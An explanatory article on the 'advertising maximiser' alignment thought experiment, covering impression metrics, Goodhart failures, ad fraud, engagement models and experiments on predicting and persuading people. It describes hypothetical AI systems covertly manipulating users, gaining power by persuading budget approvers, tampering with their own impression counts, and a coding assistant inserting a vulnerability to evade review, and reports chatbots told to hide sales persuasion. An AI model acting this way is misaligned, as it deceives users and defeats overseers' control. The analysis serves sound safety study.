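# An AI built to maximise advertising, and how it could come to manipulate people

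## What is the advertising example, and where does it come from?

The advertising maximiser is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get artificial intelligence to do what people want. In it, a company builds a capable system and instructs it only to get as many advertisements seen as possible. The worry is that the system might come to deceive people and gather power, even though nobody told it to, because both would get more advertisements seen.

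The story has five steps.

1. The company sets the objective, which is to maximise *impressions*. An impression is one recorded display of an advertisement, whether or not anyone attended to it.
2. The system gathers knowledge. It collects data on websites, phones, daily routines and interests, since a system that knows more can place more advertisements.
3. It learns to predict people. From the data it builds a model good enough to forecast, say, which headline will keep a particular woman scrolling at eleven at night.
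4. It changes people so that they see more advertisements. The same model also forecasts what she would do with different habits, moods or opinions, and some of those other versions of her spend four hours a day on the phone instead of one. The system steers her towards them.
5. It uses people to gain money, computing power or access. More servers and more screens mean more impressions, and by now the system is good at getting people to agree to things, including the people who approve its budget.

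This story makes three claims, and someone can accept the first without accepting the others. The first is that the objective rewards manipulation, which one could establish on paper from how the objective scores behaviour. The second is that a system trained on the objective would learn to manipulate, which also depends on its data, its abilities and some luck. The third is that the system would seek power, but a system could be thoroughly manipulative without ever trying to acquire a server.

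### How online advertising works

Online advertising is a market for space on people's screens. Suppose a man opens a news site on his phone. Near the top of the page is an empty rectangle, called a *slot*. In the fraction of a second before the page finishes loading, the site's software automatically auctions the slot, giving potential buyers his rough location, his device, and often a guess at his interests. Advertisers have already set their own software with whom they hope to reach and how much they will offer for the slot, which is called the *bid*.

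Many advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, so the highest bid is a poor guide to which advertisement will earn the most. The auction therefore multiplies each bid by the predicted chance that this visitor will click. For example, a shoe shop might bid $2.00 a click when the software predicts a 1 per cent chance of a click, while a mobile game bids $0.50 with a predicted chance of 5 per cent. The shoe advertisement is worth $2.00 × 0.01, or 2 cents on average, and the game advertisement is worth $0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5 cents, so the game gets the slot.

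The price the game's advertiser pays depends on the auction's rules. Under one common design, it pays the lowest price that would still have matched the shoe shop, here 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 40 cents, and only if the man clicks. Other auctions charge winners whatever they bid. Some advertisers pay per thousand impressions, whether or not anyone clicks, and others pay only for a *conversion*, the action they ultimately want, such as a purchase or a sign-up. The share of impressions that lead to a click is the *click-through rate*.

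So the third step of the story, predicting people, is already routine in advertising. The 1 and the 5 per cent come from a statistical model of past impressions. But an auction can only fill the slots that exist, and their number depends on how long people stay and how much they open. On a social network, that depends largely on a *recommender system*, software that chooses which posts, videos, products or advertisements a person sees. The imaginary maximiser fills the slots and also influences how many there are.

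### Proxies, goals, rewards and horizons

An impression count is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers care about. For example, a town that wants less crime might judge its police by reported crime, because that is the number it has. Officers can lower that number by preventing burglaries or by discouraging people from reporting them. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, includes reducing reported crime and preventing crime in a list that pairs easily measured goals with related goals that are hard to measure. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people or machines optimise it hard.

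A *goal-directed system* chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, and finds another way when one is blocked. In his essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky imagines an assistant with a web browser and limited access to its user's bank account, which is asked to buy a great television for a great price. If one shop has sold out, the assistant tries another. It might also email sellers to haggle, and it could do things its user never had in mind, such as lying to a seller. Karnofsky says the assistant "aims" for an outcome, which doesn't require it to have feelings about televisions. The click predictor in the auction is not goal-directed in this sense, because it would keep producing percentages even if a browser update hid the ad slot.

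*Reinforcement learning* is one way to produce goal-directed behaviour. A program tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it towards whatever earned more. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes a neural network that learned Atari video games from scratch, with the score as its reward, and found new tricks. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell lists bidding in advertising markets among the method's uses.

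An objective also has a *horizon*, which is how far into the future it counts consequences. A greengrocer who counts only today's takings does well to sell the bruised apples, but over a whole year he would do better to throw them away. A long horizon can also lead to harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a recommender system cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could shift a user little by little.

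### From paperclips to clicks

Several people made the arguments behind the five steps separately, over about twenty years. In the oldest, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that a machine far cleverer than people need not share their motives. His example of an arbitrary goal was not advertising but making as many paperclips as possible. If well-meaning programmers made a big enough mistake, such a machine might turn first the earth and then stretches of space into paperclip factories. The essay gives the paperclips only a few lines. Bostrom comes closer to advertising when he remarks that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its handlers to release it.

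Steve Omohundro tried to explain why very different goals should lead to the same behaviour. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that giving a system harmless goals does not make it harmless. His example in the accompanying talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will resist being unplugged. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a more everyday example, in which the robot seeks money for chess books and chess tutors. Money and computing power are *instrumental goals* here, things a system seeks because they help it reach another goal. The fifth step of the advertising story is the same argument with impressions in place of chess, and it is open to the same criticisms.

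The talk also contains an early form of the fourth step, though Omohundro applied the idea to AIs. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and end up no better off, and anyone who notices can profit from it. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving AI would remove such flaws from itself, which people cannot do so easily. Fourteen years later, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* (2022) applied the idea to people. It argued that an AI that learns human values inevitably also picks up information about human irrationality, and can then exploit people "without needing to provide value in return".

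Christiano had already applied the argument to commerce. He considers how one might get Bob to vote for a candidate named Alice. One method is to try many persuasion strategies and keep whatever works. Another is to build a good predictive model of Bob and search for actions that will lead him to vote for her. These are steps three and four of the advertising example, with a vote in place of an ad impression. Neither method helps Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because trial and error needs a measure of success and nobody has a quick one for that. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between tasks where success can be measured quickly and tasks where it can't. Companies would pursue profit as a stand-in for value to their customers, and eventually this would mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft".

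Later in 2019, Russell focused on clicks in his book *Human Compatible*, where he asks what strategy would be best for an algorithm whose objective is click-through. He argues that changing people's preferences to make their clicks easier to predict is a better strategy than showing them items they already like to click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he adds, so the algorithm gains by moving users in that direction. This is a *preference shift*, a change in what someone wants caused by what the system shows them. In the New Statesman, Russell describes the algorithms as learning to modify their environment, "in this case the user's mind", and says they are not even particularly intelligent. He wrote that all this was already happening, which is a stronger claim than that the objective would reward it.

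Advertising and the social media feed then replaced paperclips in many explanations, partly because audiences found the new example harder to dismiss. A Quanta Magazine article begins with Bostrom's factory, acknowledges that one can dismiss it as academic, and then turns to YouTube, whose recommendation algorithms aimed to maximise viewing time. One researcher reported that videos about jogging had led her to videos about ultramarathons. The motive is also easier to believe, because any company that sells advertising would like more impressions this quarter than last, while no company has a use for unlimited paperclips. The paperclip machine treats people as an obstacle or raw material, but the advertising machine's score depends entirely on their behaviour. It can therefore raise its score directly by influencing them, without building factories in space as the paperclip machine does.

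The swap has a drawback, because Russell's case concerns clicks and Quanta's concerns viewing time, and neither is quite the same objective as impressions. A subtler problem is that the early steps closely resemble what readers already see on their phones, which makes the last step, where the software acquires servers, seem more plausible than it should. Feeds that keep people up at night are not evidence that software would do this.

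In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, recalls how popular the paperclip example became after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but she illustrates the problem with a coding assistant rather than an advertising system. The assistant's training rewards it for code changes that get deployed, so it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy more changes without review. A decade ago, Dragan worried that a machine would be unable to predict what people object to. Language models have mostly removed that worry, but the one that replaced it also applies to advertising, since a system may accurately predict what people would hate and still have impressions as its target.

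### Where persuasion ends

Advertisers have always tried to change people, so whether the fourth step is any worse than ordinary advertising depends on what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition, but identified four features that existing definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An ordinary advertisement illustrates each one. A man searches for running shoes, and a shoe shop's advertisement appears above the results with the word "sponsored" beside it.

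A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. One formal test uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing with arrows from the system's decisions to the things they affect, and from those to its reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the man's opinions, the system can score higher by changing them, and so has an *incentive to influence* them. The shoe advertisement meets this test because he is more likely to click if he comes to want the shoes. Many systems that nobody minds also meet it. For example, software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn has an incentive to change what the pupils believe, and would be useless without it. A system may never act on an incentive if it has too little data or if its training settles on a mediocre strategy.

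Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that using the word this way makes no claim about whether machines have minds, and does not excuse their designers. If a system trying things at random during training places the shoe advertisement beside an article about heart attacks, that is an accident. But the case for intent is much stronger if the pairing sells shoes and the system goes on to use it wherever it works. Researchers have not agreed on a test for intent. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

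Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The paper treats it as probably necessary for manipulation. An influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. The man can tell from the word "sponsored" that somebody wants to sell him shoes, but not why he is seeing this advertisement at this moment. It is an open question how much of the reason he would have to know before the influence stopped being covert.

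On one definition of harm, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Persuading someone to buy shoes that fit and that they use is clearly harmless by this definition. Organ donation is a harder case. When a country registers everyone as a donor unless they opt out, registrations rise greatly, largely because changing a default takes effort. Some would call that a beneficial manipulation, and others reply that bypassing a person's deliberation is itself a harm.

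Small changes to the advertisement can make it harder to say whether it is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues don't think graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are clearly manipulative, even though they appeal to emotion and may give smokers no new information. True statements can also be used to manipulate, as when someone keeps a friend off a plane with accurate reports of recent crashes. The line blurs, they write, with personalised persuasive advertising. Suppose the software has found that this man buys things at one in the morning after a bad day at work, and holds the shoe advertisement back until then. Every word of the advertisement is true and it still carries its label. The incentive is present, the pattern is systematic and he doesn't know about the timing, but whether he is worse off depends on how he feels about the shoes a week later. Courts would have trouble with this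 case too. The legal scholar Lauren Willis, whose work the paper discusses, observes that the usual test of how a reasonable person would take an advertisement fits badly when the seller aimed it at one individual at one point in his day.

A definition of manipulation that suits the advertising example leaves out intent, though it then counts some accidents as manipulation. Under this definition, manipulation is covert influence that the objective rewards and that is harmful or, on reflection, unwelcome to the person. The first shoe advertisement is therefore persuasion, while the one held back until one in the morning is manipulation if the man would object on learning how it worked.

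## What exactly would a system that maximises ad impressions be maximising?

The shoe shop wants profit, but its advertising software can't work towards that directly, because profit depends on rent, returns and next year's fashions, and the shop learns the figure long after the auctions have closed. So the shop picks something it can count sooner. Sales take days to come in, clicks take seconds, and impressions register almost at once. Impressions are also far more plentiful: at a click-through rate of 1 per cent, a million impressions bring 10,000 clicks and perhaps 50 sales, so software that learns from impressions has 20,000 times as many examples as software that learns from sales.

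The impression is therefore a proxy for the click, the click for the conversion (here, a sale), and the conversion for profit. Any of these links can break:

- **Conversion to profit.** Some customers would have bought the shoes anyway, and others send them back. Software that maximises conversions can do well by advertising to people who are already on their way to the checkout.
- **Click to conversion.** Thumbs slip on small screens, and an advertisement that promises free shoes attracts people who leave when they see the price. Machines click too. HUMAN Security's *The BADBOX 2.0 Operation* describes infected devices that requested advertisements and clicked on them where their owners couldn't see.
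- **Impression to click.** An advertisement at the foot of a long article may load for thousands of readers who never scroll that far.

The last problem comes partly from how the industry counts impressions. Under the *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017) from the IAB, the trade body for online advertising, an impression counts once the advertisement has loaded on the user's device and the browser has started to draw it, even if it is far below the visible part of the page.

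The Media Rating Council (MRC), an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, defined a stricter unit, the *viewable impression*, in its *Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2014). At least half of the advertisement's pixels must be in the visible part of the browser tab in use for at least one continuous second. Video needs two seconds, and very large advertisements need only 30 per cent of their pixels to be visible. The MRC calls this an "opportunity to see", and an advertisement can qualify even if the reader is looking elsewhere. AdExchanger's *Defining Viewability* quotes a speaker who points out that such an opportunity can't show whether the advertisement worked.

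In the thought experiment, the company asks for as many advertisements as possible to be seen, but no counter records whether a person has seen one. If the company connects its system to an ordinary impression count, the system will be maximising the number of times a browser, or anything that passes for a browser, starts to render an advertisement.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart failure, which often occur together.

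*Regressional* Goodhart happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose the shoe shop tries 200 websites for a week each and then moves its whole budget to the one that sold the most. The average site sold 5 pairs and the winner sold 9. If luck explains half of the variation between sites, the best estimate for the winner's next week is 7 pairs. The shop can't avoid some drop like this, but it can allow for it in advance, and it has still picked a good site. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of Goodhart to choosing basketball players by height alone, and says it seems the easiest kind to beat.

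The damage can be much worse when some errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, in which the measure is the goal plus an error, and varies how the errors are distributed. Errors that follow a bell curve do only mild harm. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value. Impression counts could plausibly behave like this. A website can't have more real readers than there are people, but a fraudster can fake displays almost without limit, so the websites with the most impressions might be mostly fakes.

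*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range where it used to work. Suppose a news site with three advertisements on each page adds a fourth, and its advertisers sell a little more. If the site extends the trend to forty, readers can't find the article and leave. The original data were accurate, but only for pages with three or four advertisements.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. The shop's records might show that people who saw its advertisement twenty times bought more shoes than people who saw it once. Many of those frequent viewers had been searching for shoes, which is why advertising software targeted them. Showing the advertisement twenty times to everyone would multiply the impressions but add few sales. The crudest version is metric manipulation, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for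 cases such as a teacher changing the grades. A website can do something similar by reloading its ad slot every few seconds while the reader is on the same paragraph. The MRC's guidelines ask measurers to distinguish automatic reloading from activity that a person started.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Paying for impressions likewise gives outsiders a reason to manufacture them. The adversary can also be the system the company is training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for a trained system that actively manipulates the proxy it is trained on. Its experiments were not expected to capture this, because the models were too weak to do it.

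### Why an impression-maximiser buys bots

In this example with invented prices, the shoe shop gives a system $2,000 and tells it to buy as many impressions as possible. The system can buy from three sellers, one of which uses *bots*, programs that load pages as if they were people.

| Seller | Price per million impressions | Sales per million impressions | Impressions for $2,000 | Sales for $2,000 |
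|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites with real readers | $2,000 | 50 | 1 million | 50 |
| Pages crammed with advertisements | $500 | 5 | 4 million | 20 |
| Bots | $50 | 0 | 40 million | 0 |

The system buys the bot impressions. If the shop makes $60 on each sale before advertising costs, ads shown to the real readers would have left it $1,000 better off. The crammed pages would have lost it $800, and the bots lose it the full $2,000. But the system's report shows forty times as many impressions as ads shown to the real readers would have produced.

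The manager who set the target may have had good evidence for it, since more impressions probably did mean more sales among websites with real readers. But that evidence came from a period when nobody was searching the whole market for the cheapest thing that counted as an impression. Changing the target to clicks would help only until a seller offered bots that click.

### People have already done this

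Pages crammed with ads do exist, and the trade calls them made-for-advertising sites. *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), an article by the marketing company KampaignLab, reports that their share of spending among audited advertisers fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. The supply of such sites still grew, and fraud moved to internet-connected televisions. Advertisers who agree to an audit are probably more careful than others, so the sites' share of spending may be higher across the whole market.

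Several large operations have sold ad impressions that nobody saw. In a scheme called VASTFLUX, fraudsters stacked up to 25 video ads and made more than 12 billion ad requests a day, according to HotHardware's *HUMAN Researchers Take Down A Giant Ad Fraud Campaign*. BADBOX 2.0 used cheap Android devices that came with malicious software or picked it up later. HUMAN Security put the number of infected devices at more than 1 million, and Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put it at more than 10 million.

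Its successor, BADBOX 3.0, was larger still by volume. At its peak it generated about 40 billion bid requests a day, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*. That was more than 4 per cent of the connected-television traffic that HUMAN observed. The infected TV boxes played video advertisements in a hidden window while identifying themselves as well-known streaming apps. A bid request only offers a slot for sale, so advertisers didn't necessarily pay for 40 billion impressions a day.

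Some fraudsters record impressions for advertisements that were never shown. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) describes software on Videostrong's boxes that sent out the signals recording these false impressions. Another program opened hidden browser windows and scrolled, clicked, typed and played media in them. Google's investigators did not name any advertiser or ad network that had paid for this traffic.

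Nobody has a reliable total for ad fraud. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) gives a fraud rate of 5.58 per cent for the first half of 2026 and the loss estimate in its title, but the company sells protection against ad fraud and so benefits from high figures. The individual cases are better evidence. They show that counting impressions rewards people for faking them, and that this faking works on an enormous scale, even though the people responsible wanted money and not impressions for their own sake.

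### Would it bother to manipulate anyone?

If using bots to raise the impression count is easier than influencing real people, the system may have little reason to influence them. If it can write to the database that stores the count, it may not need bots either. Both possibilities are a problem for the advertising story, in which the system changes people so that they see more advertisements.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the woman whom the system would try to keep on her phone for four hours a day instead of one sees 100 advertisements an hour. The three extra hours would yield 300 impressions a day, or about 110,000 a year. At the bots' price of $50 per million, the system could buy the same number for about $5.50. Changing her habits would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

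Manipulating a user might well cost less than buying bots. A system that already chooses the posts in her feed can reorder them for almost nothing, whereas an outside company would have to pay for advertisements to reach her. A system with no upper limit on its objective could also buy bots and keep her online for longer. So the availability of bots doesn't rule out manipulation, but it means we can't assume that maximising impressions has to involve people at all.

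The company could respond by counting only verified human viewers, and the industry has moved in this direction. According to the IAB's *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024), the MRC's audience-based standard requires filtering of sophisticated invalid traffic and confirmation that a user is present. If these checks worked perfectly, bots would add nothing to the system's score, and it could raise that score only by reaching more people or getting the same people to watch for longer. The woman's extra three hours would then be worth about $219 a year, at the real-reader price of $2,000 per million, instead of $5.50.

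The fix for fraud therefore makes the original story more plausible, because the objective depends on people again. But real checks are imperfect. A request from a BADBOX 3.0 device looked to buyers like a familiar app playing a full video advertisement in an ordinary household. A capable system would have to compare the resources needed to fool the check with those needed to influence people, and the better option could change each time the check improved.

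### Is longer use a sign that people are happier?

If the checks work and every viewer is real, a company might argue that its objective is harmless because people who stay longer must like what they see. The company would be treating engagement (the time people spend and what they click on, share or reply to) as a proxy for their welfare.

*When Social Learning meets Machine Learning* (Germano and Lovo, 2026) lists several reasons an advertising business wants more of users' time: the platform learns more about their tastes, shows them more of the right advertisements, and can charge advertisers more. In the paper's preliminary model of a search engine that maximises reading time, the engine is good for users who are simply shopping. But when users mistake personalised results for a fair sample of the internet, their beliefs can become extreme and they read for longer than is socially optimal.

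The problem can arise even without misaligned business incentives. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imagine a platform whose only aim is its users' happiness, but which can observe only their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, without knowing whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take them away.

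In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self knows what it wants from a visit and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive self just reacts to the latest post, and if the post appeals to it, the user carries on to the next one automatically. The reflective self gets to decide about leaving only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
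- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. The reflective self enjoys an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the user wants to leave but stays for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more posts, losing *W* on each one. Adding the phases together gives:

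Average posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness increases the number of posts viewed in the first formula and reduces the user's gain in the second. For example, let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.9. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user views 10 posts on average and gains 10 points. If *p* rises to 0.8, she views 14 posts and gains only 6 points. At 0.9, she views 19 posts and gains 1 point. Slightly above that, visiting is no longer worthwhile, so she stops opening the app and her views drop from about 20 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey".

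The platform could also have reached 19 posts by making its content interesting for longer, without making it moreish. The user would then have gained 19 points. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the length of the visit alone.

Maximising engagement isn't always bad in this model. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the user ends up close to the best possible outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad. Where moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and welfare rise together for a while and then diverge. Worse content can also raise engagement. Someone trying to connect headphones to a phone will spend longer watching several poor tutorials than one good one.

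The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how moreish any actual platform is. It also assumes that the reflective self can predict how a visit will go. Someone who keeps underestimating the pull of the feed might never quit, so the real losses could be larger. Finally, the model holds users' preferences fixed, so the platform profits from impulses they already had rather than from giving them new opinions or habits.

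Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order, including on whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

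The ranking favoured angry posts. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed, or about half the usual spread between posts, and 0.75 higher among political posts. Ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Participants rated the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones overall, and they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and a misleading one for politics. This fits the distinction between crisps and salad, because the effect of ranking for engagement depended on the kind of post.

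The audit can't show that the ranking had a lasting effect on anyone. It covered a single period and left out advertisements, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Milli and colleagues also point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on polarisation over periods of up to three months.

They also tried ranking the same posts, about twenty per person, by what each participant had said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed roughly the same.

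## Could it learn to predict people and change their minds?

To keep someone watching, a system has to predict what she will watch. Suppose a woman opens a video app run by a system that counts ad impressions, and the system has to pick her first video. Half the app's users prefer cooking and half prefer football. She stays long enough to see 10 advertisements if the video matches her taste, but only 2 if it doesn't. With no information about her, the system gets 6 impressions on average, whichever video it picks. If it can predict her taste, it gets 10, a gain of 4 impressions a visit.

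The value of information is the average result of choosing after learning it, minus the average result of the best choice without it. Even unreliable information can be worth having. A guess that is right 80 per cent of the time yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 impressions, which is 2.4 more than the system would get without the guess. If the woman opens the app 300 times a year, the guess brings in 720 extra impressions, worth $1.44 at the earlier price of $2,000 per million. Her shoe size is worth nothing here, because the system would pick the same video whatever the size.

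Companies collect data because of sums like this one, but the click predictor in an ad auction doesn't do the sum. It learns from whatever its engineers record and cannot request more. The second step of the advertising story, in which the system itself gathers knowledge, needs a goal-directed system that treats buying this woman's location history as a possible action, calculates that the purchase would pay for itself, and makes it. The prediction models described below all learned from data that people had decided to collect, so they are evidence about the third step, not the second.

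### How well can AI predict people?

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The tasks included choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, picking lotteries and trying to remember letters.

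The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave an average probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a new participant went on to make, compared with about 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric averages, worked out from the published scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than plain Llama when the task changed, for example when a story about spaceships became one about magic carpets, or when participants solved logic problems, which were not in the training data.

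*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's success as evidence that it works like a human mind. Those concerns need not matter for advertising, since a correct forecast of a click is useful however the software produces it. A bigger limitation for advertising is that Centaur's tasks are short and artificial. Choosing between two slot machines in a laboratory involves fewer considerations than deciding whether to put down a phone.

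Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict how particular people would answer survey questions. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, starting with their life stories and making up follow-up questions. The researchers then asked a language model to answer the survey as each person would. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. The participants also answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers each time.

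| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics, such as age, race and region | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic profile predicted people's answers barely better than giving everybody the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's consistency in repeating their own answers. But the extra information didn't help at all with five games played for real money, in which the simulated people behaved more rationally than the real ones. This is a serious limitation for advertising, because advertisers care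 more about what people do with their money than what they say in surveys.

Predicting groups is easier. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a system small enough to run on a laptop correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups on opinion surveys 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Claude did better on new questions, where its predicted answers for a group differed from the real ones by 3.7 percentage points, against 4.7 for the small system. This might be accurate enough for an advertiser deciding which of two slogans to show pensioners in Portugal.

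Meta has gone further and tried to predict brain activity. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model that predicts the results of fMRI scans from video, sound or text. These scans track brain activity through changes in blood flow. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation between a typical participant's own scan and that average. The model predicted the average better than it predicted individuals.

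Because Meta earns its money from advertising, people have wondered whether it will test advertisements on simulated brains. The Keyword reports that Meta has announced no plans to put TRIBE v2 into its advertising products, and *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2* describes the model's licence as non-commercial. But an outside developer has built *Ad Brain Scorer*, an online demonstration that uses the model to rate advertisements on seven "cognitive dimensions".

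Such ratings may not be very useful. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, ran the earlier version of TRIBE on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos to check whether the predicted brain response was stronger at the moments viewers replayed most. The correlation was 0.058, indistinguishable from zero and no better than the one for the loudness of the soundtrack. The predicted response didn't track views or likes either, but that test was weaker because all the videos were already popular. A more elaborate method seemed to reach a correlation of 0.47, but the researchers could match it by ignoring the predicted brain response and guessing the average replay pattern of other videos.

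Advertisers have had more success with simpler methods. Rijo (2026), in *Half of Kroger's Meta and DV360 spend went to low-converting ads*, reports that a model from the company Vidmob sorted 1,934 advertisements for Kroger, an American supermarket chain, into high and low converters. It was right 81 per cent of the time on advertisements it hadn't seen before. Kroger still plans to test the result in the market, which is worth doing because the advertisements with the most conversions may have gone to people who were about to buy groceries anyway.

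The system faces the same problem in moving from the third step of the story to the fourth. To change what someone does, it has to predict the difference an advertisement would make. It can't observe that difference for any one person, because each person either sees the advertisement or doesn't. The best evidence about influence therefore comes from experiments that randomly assign people to see different things.

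### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment of this kind on shoppers. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive afterwards. Their software randomly picked a fifth of the books on offer and treated them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others on average. Someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

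The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone which books, if any, the system had seemed to favour. The detection score below is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed nothing scored zero.

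| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The persuading chatbot, with instructions to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

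Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, the share who took a sponsored book more than doubled. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people.

The labels did surprisingly little. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent could also be chance, though the researchers chose the group size to detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may have a modest effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. The chatbot's tactics make this plausible. It praised sponsored books lavishly in nearly every conversation, but the praise did not predict who would choose one.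 Success went with running down the alternatives, by adding caveats to them or describing them flatly. A label on one book gives no warning that the lukewarm description of the book beside it is also a sales tactic. (The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so these are correlations.)

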